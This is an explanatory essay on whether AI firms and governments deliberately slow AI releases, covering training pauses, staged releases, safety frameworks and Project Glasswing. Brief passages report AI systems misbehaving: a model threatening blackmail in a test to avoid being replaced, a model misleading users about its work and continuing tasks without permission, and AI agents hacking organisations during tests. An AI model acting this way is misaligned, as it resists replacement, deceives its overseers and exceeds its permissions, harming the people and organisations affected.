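# Do AI Firms and Governments Deliberately Slow the Release of AI Capabilities?

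## What it means to hold back an AI capability

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and they usually have a new model for weeks or months before their customers do. This gap has fed a popular belief that the leading firms could offer the public much stronger AI than they do, and that they agree with one another or with governments to hold it back so that people have time to get used to it. Delays do happen, and several firms announced them in 2026. It is harder to say whether firms delay in order to give people time to adjust. The answer depends on what a firm delays, at which point, and who decides.

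### From training to release

Training has two stages. In pretraining, which is long and expensive, the model learns from a vast amount of data. In post-training, the developer turns the result into a usable assistant, partly through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. The developer saves copies of the model at various points, called snapshots, and may keep a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards. Anthropic mentions both in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026. When a firm is said to "have" some ability, that ability may therefore belong to a snapshot that nobody could have sold.

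A developer can delay a model before training starts. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed pretraining of the company's next model from November to January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He attributed the decision to a higher standard of safety, not to any particular incident, and said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with progress by January. A developer can also pause partway through training, by suspending reinforcement learning runs or postponing the largest ones.

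Testing begins during training and continues after it. Developers often compare the new model with an older one they have already judged safe enough to release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this a relative capability assessment. Outside testers, including government organisations, may also examine the model. A worrying result can halt work at once. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its upcoming model Astra. The next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it was pausing all internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

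The next stage is internal deployment, which outsiders see least. Apollo Research (2025), a safety research group, defines it as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Staff might use the model to write code or run experiments. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that such a system may run code on company servers or alter live products, which a public chatbot cannot do. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that a model should count as internally deployed if its work shapes the developer's own research or operations, even if the public can also use it, and that "unreleased" is a separate label. The distinction is useful here because a firm benefits from a model its staff use every day while everyone else waits, but gains very little from one that sits idle.

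Anthropic has also delayed internal use of its models. It held a 24-hour review, its first of the kind, before letting staff widely use an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in November the company added a 14-day wait before a new model may help improve future ones. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* describes a debate inside both firms over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

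When a firm does release a model, it often starts with a limited preview for selected organisations or vetted users. General release, to anyone who signs up or pays, comes last. In a staged release, a firm opens a model to progressively wider groups or in progressively stronger versions. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get it first. Fortune (2026) reported that a still smaller group of "alpha testers" who protect critical infrastructure got full access to its hacking skills. A firm can also release one model in different configurations, as Anthropic (2026) did when it issued a new model as both Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 because of the model's capabilities.

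The release gap is the time between a model's first internal deployment and its general release. If only the end of training is known, the gap is counted from then. Mythos Preview was announced 42 days after internal use began, which is consistent with the "at least six weeks" given in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). The model was not generally released when it was announced, so the gap was still open on 7 April.

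### Slowing development and slowing release

People use "slowdown" to mean several things. Business Standard lists delaying a large training run, holding back a release, limiting access to dangerous capabilities, and requiring more security or more outside testing before work continues. "Pacing", the industry's preferred term in 2026, means deliberately slowing progress, but it is ambiguous unless the speaker specifies what is being slowed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei applies it to development. He wants firms to take enough time to make their models safe, but does not want them to halt training.

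OpenAI slowed development in the summer of 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, it disclosed a two-week pause in RL training on its latest models intended for deployment, and said that its largest planned RL run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI went without the delayed capability too, because it had no stronger model hidden from the public.

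Anthropic's Mythos Preview is the clearest case of slowing release. The company's staff were already using the model, but Anthropic chose not to offer it for general sale because its ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers would help attackers as well as defenders. Partner organisations that maintain important software got access, but only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic added in a footnote that its safety framework, the published policy that ties safeguards to what its models can do, had not required this decision.

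A delay in development can also delay release. Astra came out some weeks late "because everything was paused", Fortune reported. A company can also cancel a release without ending development. OpenAI called off the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests in which the model sometimes misled users about what it had done and continued tasks without permission. The company still hopes to build future models on the same base model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted*.

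The popular belief is that finished AI capabilities are being held back from release. A pause in training is weak evidence for this, however dramatic the announcement, because it delays the development of new capabilities rather than the release of finished ones. Reports that treat the two as the same exaggerate how many finished capabilities are being withheld.

### How several firms come to delay at once

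Rivals can end up delaying a capability at the same time in four ways, and only one requires an agreement between them, though simultaneous delay looks suspicious.

The most mundane explanation for simultaneous delays is that each firm decided independently. Every developer tests its models and finds problems in some of them, so when several firms each release several models a year, some delays will overlap by chance. A firm may also hold back for its own reasons. Amodei has said that Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and held it back because it feared setting off an arms race. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* quotes his estimate that this probably gave the world a few extra months.

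Rivals may also react alike to the same shock. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Nine days later Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar admissions by Meta in August and Google in September. OpenAI paused RL training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its pre-release models and, for several weeks, its riskier RL environments. Similar behaviour by rivals is called parallel conduct, whether or not they agreed to it.

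The pauses in this case have two possible explanations. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited them to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of rival firms asked the US government to help build a means of slowing AI development. Both companies endorsed the letter within hours. But the letter called for a future mechanism and committed nobody to a pause that summer, and each firm had just had an incident of its own. Those incidents are enough to explain the pauses, though the letter may also have had some influence.

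An agreement is a mutual commitment between rivals to act in a certain way. It may be written, spoken or implied, and competition law has its own test for when one exists. Amodei's September essay, one of several public calls that month for a joint slowdown, proposes such an agreement among firms in democratic countries. He concedes that some forms are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

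Finally, a government can order firms to wait, which delays them all at the same time even if they never communicate with each other. Officials often stop short of an order. According to Dawn, an American executive order of June 2026 asked firms to submit their most capable models for government cybersecurity testing before release, but left them free to decline. A firm may also tell officials about a delay it has already chosen, which outsiders could easily mistake for a government order. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

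Any of the four can be open or concealed, and many real cases are a mixture. Anthropic made its November decision alone and published it. In August 2026 leading firms accepted a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. The arrangement was reported in the press (Nolan, 2026), but the White House had no plans to publish the text (Fortune, 2026). The US National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to confine certain cryptography research to small teams working closely with the agency before the public knew about the matter, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, a summary of press reports. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they had consulted the government closely on what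 to disclose and when. That episode concerned research findings rather than a product launch, but it shows that firms and a government can keep something quiet together for a while and may later admit it.

### Five statements inside one claim

"They are holding it back" sounds like a single claim. It contains five:

1. A firm delayed a capability.
2. The firm chose the delay.
3. The purpose was to limit backlash.
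4. The firm agreed on the delay with others.
5. The parties concealed the agreement.

Two dates are enough for the first: when the firm had the ability and when outsiders got it. The second requires some sign that the firm could have released earlier, meaning that the model was ready, there were enough chips to serve customers, and no authority was blocking the release.

The third is about motive. Backlash here means hostile public, press, user or political reaction that could make a firm lose customers, staff or freedom from regulation. The best evidence of this motive would be a record from the time of the decision that shows managers weighing that reaction. Talk of giving society time is not enough to establish it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry may have to pace development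 so that society can "harden" around new capabilities. He was speaking after a security breach, about development rather than release, and strengthening society's defences is different from overcoming its dislike of AI.

The fourth statement requires evidence that the parties made a commitment to each other, such as messages, minutes, testimony, or behaviour that would make no sense for a firm acting alone. The fifth assumes the fourth is true and adds that the parties hid their agreement. If rivals agreed to wait purely for safety, the fourth would be true and the third false.

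The popular claim is fully true only if all five statements hold. Someone who is certain of the first, and gives each of the others an even chance provided the earlier ones hold, should put the probability of the whole claim at one in sixteen. Anthropic's own account of Mythos Preview establishes the first two statements. Anthropic cites the danger of cyberattacks as its motive, and nothing in its account suggests a pact with a rival.

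People sometimes go from evidence of a delay straight to a claim of collusion, without establishing that either company delayed on purpose. In an invented example, Alder, an AI company, finishes a model in February and puts it on sale in August. In September, a former engineer posts a recording from March in which the model repairs a large program unaided. A week later, an employee of Alder's rival, Birch, accidentally reveals that Birch had a similar model that spring. Readers conclude that because both companies had the capability and kept quiet, they must have made a pact. But the recording and the sale date prove only that Alder delayed a capability. The evidence would be the same if Alder had spent the spring waiting for chips and Birch had spent it fixing a faulty safeguard, with neither knowing what the other was doing.

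Alder and Birch both hid a model, but that is hardly any evidence of a secret agreement, because AI firms routinely hide models with or without one. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, criticises firms for developing models in secret and announcing them only on release.

### Five explanations for delay

There are five competing explanations for the delays that do occur. The first is the popular belief that firms ration new capabilities, perhaps by hidden coordination, so that the public can adjust and backlash stays small. The safety explanation is that a firm waits because its model could do serious harm and the safeguards are not ready. The commercial explanation is that a model may cost too much to serve, rivals may copy it by training their own systems on its answers, or it may be worth more as a private research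 tool. AI researchers raised these considerations in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The government explanation is that officials asked for the delay or imposed it. The last explanation is the 2026 campaign for a joint slowdown, in which firms and their employees argued publicly that all firms should slow together because any firm that slowed alone would be at too great a disadvantage.

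## The case that firms hold AI back to let the public adjust

People who believe that AI firms hold back their technology seldom explain the idea at length. A forum user, razodactyl, came close in *The AGI Race That Might Not Be a Race*, which asks readers to suppose that every major AI company has already built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that outperforms people at almost every mental task. In this scenario, each company keeps its AGI on its own servers, sells a series of slightly better models, and concludes from its rivals' modest releases that they are behind. The companies need no pact because they mislead one another without knowing it. The post is a thought experiment written with help from ChatGPT. It offers no evidence and does not mention backlash.

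A stronger version of the argument starts with how the public would react to a large jump in AI ability, which threatens jobs, frightens voters and attracts regulators. A firm that expects such a jump has a reason to release it in small steps, because customers who are used to one model will probably accept a slightly better one without much fuss. It can do this because its staff get new models before its customers do. Its leaders have said publicly that society needs time. Rivals face the same public, so they would also gain from holding back, as long as all of them did so.

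Sam Altman of OpenAI provided the most quotable support. In January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT appeared, the journalist Connie Loizos asked him when the next model, GPT-4, would come out. According to *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, he replied that OpenAI would release it once it was confident of doing so safely. He added that OpenAI would generally release technology "much more slowly than people would like" and hold it back for longer than they wanted. GPT-4 went on sale that March. One reader of the transcript doubted that OpenAI could keep to this approach, since competition would push every firm to release sooner.

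The premises are all at least partly true: firms worry about the public, they have models they do not yet sell, and some talk about giving society time. But these premises would also be true of a firm that was merely short of chips, so the argument still needs evidence that a firm delayed a release because it was worried about the public.

### Iterative deployment

The closest thing to an open statement of the popular belief is OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment, under which the firm releases successive systems gradually so that it and society can learn and adapt. In a comment to a US government agency on open model weights, OpenAI described the policy as gradually putting more capable AI into people's hands and "helping society adjust to these new technologies".

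The policy grew out of an earlier attempt to hold a model back. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared malicious use. It then released larger and larger versions over about nine months. OpenAI explains in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to picture AGI as a sudden event, which made it sensible to treat even weak systems with great caution. It now expects a long series of increasingly useful systems, each of which teaches developers how to make the next one safe. On this view, releasing a model helps safety, gives society time to adapt, and lets people enjoy the benefits.

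OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. Miles Brundage, formerly the company's policy lead, has accused it of rewriting its history (Fortune, *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety*, 2025). In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) now calls the original worry about GPT-2 misplaced, but credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, gives the fullest account of what society could do with the extra time. In it, OpenAI argues that a gradual transition would let people and policymakers understand what is happening, try the systems for themselves, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. Allowing time for regulation fits badly with the popular belief that firms go slowly partly to avoid alarming lawmakers into regulating them. These aims are opposed, even though either could lead a firm to release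 its models slowly.

Two other passages in that essay come closer to what believers have in mind. OpenAI wrote that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the harms, including social and economic disruption, began to outweigh the benefits. It also wrote that AGI developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments, and that slowing down might be important "to give society enough time to adapt" even if safety engineering did not require it. The second passage does connect joint restraint with public adjustment, but it describes a possible future slowdown, mainly in development, and OpenAI published it on its own website.

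OpenAI has repeated this theme since. In April 2026 Altman wrote that society needs time to contend with each new level of AI capability. He expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious problems before going further. In June Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, called for an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when needed, so that "societal resilience" could keep up. They compared AI with the car, which became broadly beneficial once societies had seat belts, driving licences and crash tests. The concern here, as in Altman's remark about letting society "harden", is defence against harm.

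By the end of the year, OpenAI was giving a different main reason for limits. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the company argued in an essay of 30 November 2026 that superintelligence should not become too capable relative to people because people must remain in control. It said that in September it had temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models so that it could work on safety and security, and did not give public adjustment as the reason.

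This evidence shows only that one firm has a publicly announced policy of gradual release. The policy is largely an argument for releasing things early. Altman told Loizos that it was better to release a weak and imperfect ChatGPT while the stakes were low than to wait and present society with several years of progress at once. By that reasoning, a firm that hid an AGI would be creating the kind of shock that gradual release is meant to prevent.

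Those who believe firms hold AI back can fairly reply that a firm could build far ahead of the public and release the results in small steps, which from outside would look exactly like iterative deployment. OpenAI has left open some forms of withholding. It wrote that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might limit the model to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed without releasing the AI itself. However, OpenAI made this conditional on risk and did not mention unpopularity.

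If a firm steadily rations its progress, the delay between reaching a capability and releasing it should also keep growing, unless a rival releases something better and forces the firm to catch up. Suppose a firm's models improve by twelve equal steps a year and the firm releases nine of them. After one year the public has the ninth step, which the firm reached three months earlier. After four years the public has the thirty-sixth, which the firm reached a year earlier. A delay for testing need not grow this way. A delay that stayed at a few weeks or months over many years would therefore be evidence against steady rationing, though a firm might still hold back a single alarming model.

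To ration capabilities, a firm must also know which ones its models have. *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2023), a report by the US consultancy Gladstone AI for the State Department, notes that users can take years to discover everything a model can do, and that developers are often surprised by their own systems. A firm can delay a whole model without knowing everything it can do, but would find it much harder to release its abilities one at a time.

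Releasing a capability also doesn't mean that the public adjusts to it. Altman recalled in the interview that developers had been able to use the model behind ChatGPT for about ten months before OpenAI turned it into a chatbot. He had expected someone else to build one. So the capability that surprised the public in November 2022 had been on sale for most of that year. A reader objected that OpenAI's rules had long forbidden most interesting uses of chatbots. If that is right, the company was partly responsible for the delay. Either way, hardly anyone had got used to the model by the time ChatGPT came out.

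OpenAI still sees a gap between what AI can do and what people actually get out of it. In *AI for self empowerment* (2026), the company called this gap the "capability overhang" and urged the world to track it. It would be odd for a firm that wanted the public to have less AI to complain about this gap, but a company that sells subscriptions would be expected to.

The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business* expresses the same suspicion about the whole policy in its title: if selling a model helps society adapt, then OpenAI serves the public by doing what is good for its business. Outside critics have mostly worried that OpenAI releases models too readily. One of them, the governance researcher Robert Trager, told Fortune that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each changes little, and that OpenAI's new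 systems might differ greatly from its old ones. He also found it strange that the company would rely less on testing in a secure environment.

Altman has since rejected something close to the popular belief. In the autumn of 2026 he told Politico that he would not accept limits on access to AI in return for a guarantee against large-scale hacking, misuse and fraud, according to УНІАН's *Глава OpenAI розповів, чим світу доведеться пожертвувати заради переваг ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of the interview. He made an exception for catastrophic risks, such as a serious loss of control over AI. If he meant it, he would be unlikely to withhold a model merely to spare people an unpleasant surprise. A chief executive's public remarks are weak evidence of what the company does, and this is equally true of his 2023 promise to hold back technology.

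### What researchers said about public sentiment

In the survey they submitted to the State Department in November 2023, Harris and colleagues reported conversations with researchers at large US technology companies. These researchers suggested that their employers' decisions about developing or releasing breakthrough models, and about investing in safety, were "heavily influenced by concerns over public sentiment". The companies were particularly worried that a release might provoke a government or regulatory response that would hurt their existing revenue.

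The passage does not give the number of researchers, where they worked or what Gladstone asked them, so the remark about public sentiment could rest on the word of two researchers or of twenty. The figure of more than two hundred people comes from Gladstone's separate action plan of February 2024, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024). That plan drew on thirteen months of conversations with officials in three countries, cloud providers, safety organisations and technical experts, and "formal and informal contacts" at the leading AI firms were only one of the groups consulted.

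The passage is still the most direct evidence that firms consider public reaction when they decide what to release, but it does not establish that this makes them wait. Concern about public reaction may also lead a firm to release a model sooner, if it fears looking slow. The motive the researchers described was protecting revenue, and the passage doesn't mention giving people time to adjust. The reference to existing revenue also suggests established technology companies more than young ones such as Anthropic, which had little revenue to lose in 2023.

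Google's behaviour that year fits the description. Loizos mentioned to Altman that Google had told its employees its technology was too imperfect to release and might damage the company's reputation. Altman said he hoped journalists would hold Google to that comment when it launched something anyway. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public two months later. Worry about its reputation may well have led Google to delay Bard, but not for long once ChatGPT had become a success.

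In Gladstone's action plan, Harris and colleagues wrote that competitive pressure was pushing the leading firms to invest in capabilities at the expense of safety and security. TIME reported that some staff also told Gladstone their employers had inadequate containment and security, and that many of them feared they would lose influence over important decisions if they spoke publicly. Someone who knew that a firm was rationing its models might keep quiet for the same reason, so the lack of public testimony is not strong evidence against the popular belief.

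The authors' action plan recommended a new regulatory agency, and one of them, Mark Beall, launched a political fundraising group for AI safety. VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* reported that Gladstone called the group entirely independent of the company. The authors' own views are a reason to treat their interpretation with some caution, but hardly a reason to think they invented the conversations.

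The survey also found that some people were concerned that company lawyers were preventing researchers from mentioning catastrophic risks in their papers and public statements. If they were right, firms were keeping quiet about dangers because they feared the public's reaction, whereas a firm that wanted to prepare people for powerful AI would have let its researchers discuss those dangers.

### Products that changed because of public reaction

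The best-documented case is OpenAI's watermark for detecting AI text, a hidden pattern in ChatGPT's writing that software could recognise. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the tool had been ready for about a year and that staff had debated it for about two years. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes an insider who told the newspaper that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button". The newspaper had seen internal documents, so outsiders can tell what the company knew at the time.

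OpenAI knew that opinion was divided. In a survey it commissioned in April 2023, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one (quoted in Willison, 2024). But in another internal survey, nearly a third of ChatGPT users said one would put them off (The Decoder, *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it*, 2024). OpenAI said it hesitated because people could defeat the watermark with a translation system or by similar means, although it survived paraphrasing. That may be true, but OpenAI could also have been trying to avoid losing users.

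This case shows that OpenAI has measured likely reactions to a product, a watermark for ChatGPT, and then left it unreleased. OpenAI feared a backlash before anyone had protested, but from its customers rather than the wider public, which wanted the tool. The watermark would have made AI easier to spot without adding to what ChatGPT could do, and it might have helped teachers and readers adjust to ChatGPT.

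Microsoft delayed its Recall feature after an outcry. Recall takes frequent screenshots of a Windows computer so that its owner can search past activity. Microsoft announced it in May 2024 and planned to ship it on 18 June. Security researchers then showed how easily an intruder could read the stored data. On 7 June Microsoft switched the feature off by default, and six days later it removed Recall from the launch. Recall reached ordinary users in April 2025, about ten months late and with better protection. Microsoft made each decision publicly. Recall is a Windows feature, and its delay is weak evidence of how capable Microsoft's AI models were.

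OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 is a closer case, because the company restricted something the model could clearly do. Sora 2 launched on 30 September 2025, and users soon made offensive videos of Martin Luther King Jr. On 16 October, OpenAI paused depictions of King at his estate's request. Four days later, in a joint statement with the actor Bryan Cranston and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, it promised stronger protection against the use of people's likenesses without consent. OpenAI announced no end date for the pause. It acted openly, after the videos had spread. If it had wanted to introduce the ability gradually, it could have launched with those limits.

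OpenAI dropped Sora in 2026. In an interview that July, summarised in Chinese in *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026), Altman said that Sora was good, but that coding agents were more important and OpenAI wanted its computing power and staff for them. He compared the decision with an earlier one to abandon robotics when work on GPT-3 began. Someone who knew only about the outcry and the closure could easily misread the case and conclude that public anger had ended the product.

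Public hostility has had a more tangible effect on data centres. Opponents blocked or delayed 48 projects worth more than $150 billion in 2025, according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*. In the spring of 2026, voters in a Missouri city removed half the council over a $6 billion data centre, which was then blocked, and Maine was moving towards a statewide ban. Fewer data centres mean less computing power, so the backlash may be slowing the public's access to AI. But local opponents imposed these delays on firms that were trying to build faster.

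### Firms that publicise alarming abilities

The leading firms often frighten people about AI, which they would presumably avoid if they were trying to keep the public calm. Half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, and only 22% of Generation Z are excited about it, according to the Pew and Gallup polls that Axios cites. Yet Amodei repeated his warning of a "serious employment crisis" just after Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview. Altman called this "fear-based marketing". Axios concluded that AI companies were not focused on consumer backlash at all, and might regret it once they had public shareholders.

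Such openness had already brought Anthropic bad publicity. In May 2025 it published a 120-page safety report on its new model, Claude Opus 4. In one test, Anthropic placed the model in a fictional firm, where it learned from emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. When the testers prompted it to consider the long-term consequences, the model frequently threatened to reveal the affair. Goldman (2025) recounted in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* that headlines about blackmail followed, and that some people on social media said the results made them distrust both the model and Anthropic. Anthropic had released the model despite the results, with stricter safeguards than any of its predecessors.

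Goldman thought the episode might teach other firms to disclose less. There were already signs of reticence. Google had published its safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it was not a frontier model. Neither firm admitted to fearing a backlash, but both released their models on time without the safety information. Together with the complaint about company lawyers, this suggests that bad publicity affects what firms tell the public about their models more than when they release them, since a firm loses much less by withholding a report than by withholding a product.

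Alarm may even be good for business. Anthropic called for a way to pause AI development days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public, and not long after a funding round valued it at nearly $1 trillion. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that warnings like these can look like a business strategy to sceptics. If the sceptics are right, a firm has a reason to publicise a model it will not sell rather than keep it secret. Even if they are wrong about Anthropic's motives, the announcements are hard to reconcile with a plan to keep the public calm.

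People have argued about Mythos Preview more than any other withheld model, but public adjustment hardly features in the argument. *Researchers Are Furious Over Anthropic’s Hidden AI Limits* (2026) sets out three theories of the delay. Two are commercial, and the third is Anthropic's own safety explanation, which involves giving time to cybersecurity researchers rather than the public.

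## The case that delays are safety measures

AI firms were holding models back for safety reasons almost four years before ChatGPT. A firm that waits because its model is dangerous should be able to name the harm, show that the model can cause it, and release the model once protection is in place. The safety explanation is therefore easier to check than a claim about public feeling.

### GPT-2 in 2019

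On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which it had trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. The full model had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, but OpenAI released only a much smaller version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts. It knew that some researchers could build an equivalent, but it expected that withholding the full model would limit how many did so at first and give people in the field more time to discuss the consequences.

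OpenAI released the larger versions in stages, finishing on 5 November, as Synced (2019) reported. The table uses OpenAI's August figures for the model sizes, which are slightly larger than its original ones.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% |

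*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the staged release of GPT-2, explains that the time between releases allowed for analysis of risks and benefits as the models grew. Outside partners did some of this work. Researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had selected the GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies.

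In November OpenAI nevertheless reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, only slightly above the previous model's 6.72, which made the company more willing to release it. It is more likely that the fear was exaggerated for models of that generation than that the delay prevented misuse, because other developers had released larger models since August without any obvious wave of abuse.

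Several of those developers had held back at first. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington adopted a similar staged approach. OpenAI discussed these contacts openly and concluded that coordination was difficult but possible. This joint, public restraint addressed a named danger and lasted less than a year.

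Academics reacted mostly negatively to OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model, according to Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), and some critics accused the company of seeking press coverage. Packt Hub collected similar comments, including from the researcher Anima Anandkumar, who accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that AI research could not continue safely unless researchers considered how people might misuse their models. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI thought the process was worth repeating. Altman later came to see the worry as misplaced, but that does not mean it was insincere.

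### How a safety framework produces a delay

In 2019, OpenAI decided each step of GPT-2's staged release case by case. In late 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic published their first safety frameworks to set out in advance which test results would call for a delay.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was still applying in September 2026, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. It deals only with severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each danger has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly worsens an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" if it opens up an unprecedented kind of threat.

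The procedure starts with automated tests. OpenAI runs them on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. The company decides beforehand which scores would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the results and can ask for a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to misuse the model.

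If the group concludes that the model has crossed a threshold, staff must work out how the harm could occur, choose safeguards against each route, and measure how well those safeguards work. The group can then recommend release, more testing, stronger safeguards, or narrower access. OpenAI's leaders make the decision, and a board committee oversees it. A model that fails goes back for more work, so nobody can predict how long the process will take.

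A High rating mainly delays release, because most of the safeguards must be ready before outsiders get the model. A Critical rating can also delay development, because the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" if a model reaches that level before the company has specified matching safeguards.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July leaves more to judgement. It has four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, AI in a position to sabotage the organisations that rely on it, and AI that automates or dramatically accelerates research. Anthropic now describes the argument for safety that a developer should be able to make, instead of specifying a fixed list of controls for each future level of capability. It also separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry,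 which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a firmer policy, under which it committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* observes that the company could use them to signal that the risk across the industry was unacceptably high, even if it decided to proceed.

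OpenAI and Anthropic may both relax their rules in response to competitors. If another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. If Anthropic is clearly ahead and has a model that reaches its threshold for automating research, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

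Anthropic has also promised that if it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will hold back its own until it can show the same. Two firms with published rules of this kind could slow down together, or abandon a delay together, without private contact. Simultaneous delays are therefore weaker evidence of a secret agreement than they would be if each firm ignored what the other was doing.

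### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 mainly because of the risk of cyberattacks. Its framework did not require this, probably because none of its four thresholds covers cyberattacks. In the model's system card, Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophe from new chemical or biological weapons would remain low even if it released the model to everyone.

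Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to organisations that could repair the software flaws the model found. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

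Google is a partner in Project Glasswing and competes with Anthropic in frontier models, which invites suspicion. Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* called the project a cartel, though it praised the restraint and accepted that informal coordination might be the best option for a time. It also noted that delaying general release would make it harder for rivals to copy the model. But Anthropic's published terms limit what partners may do with Mythos Preview and do not require Google to hold back a model of its own. Anthropic also announced the whole arrangement on the day it began.

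On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners had already found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. It expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months, so the partners had roughly that long to make repairs.

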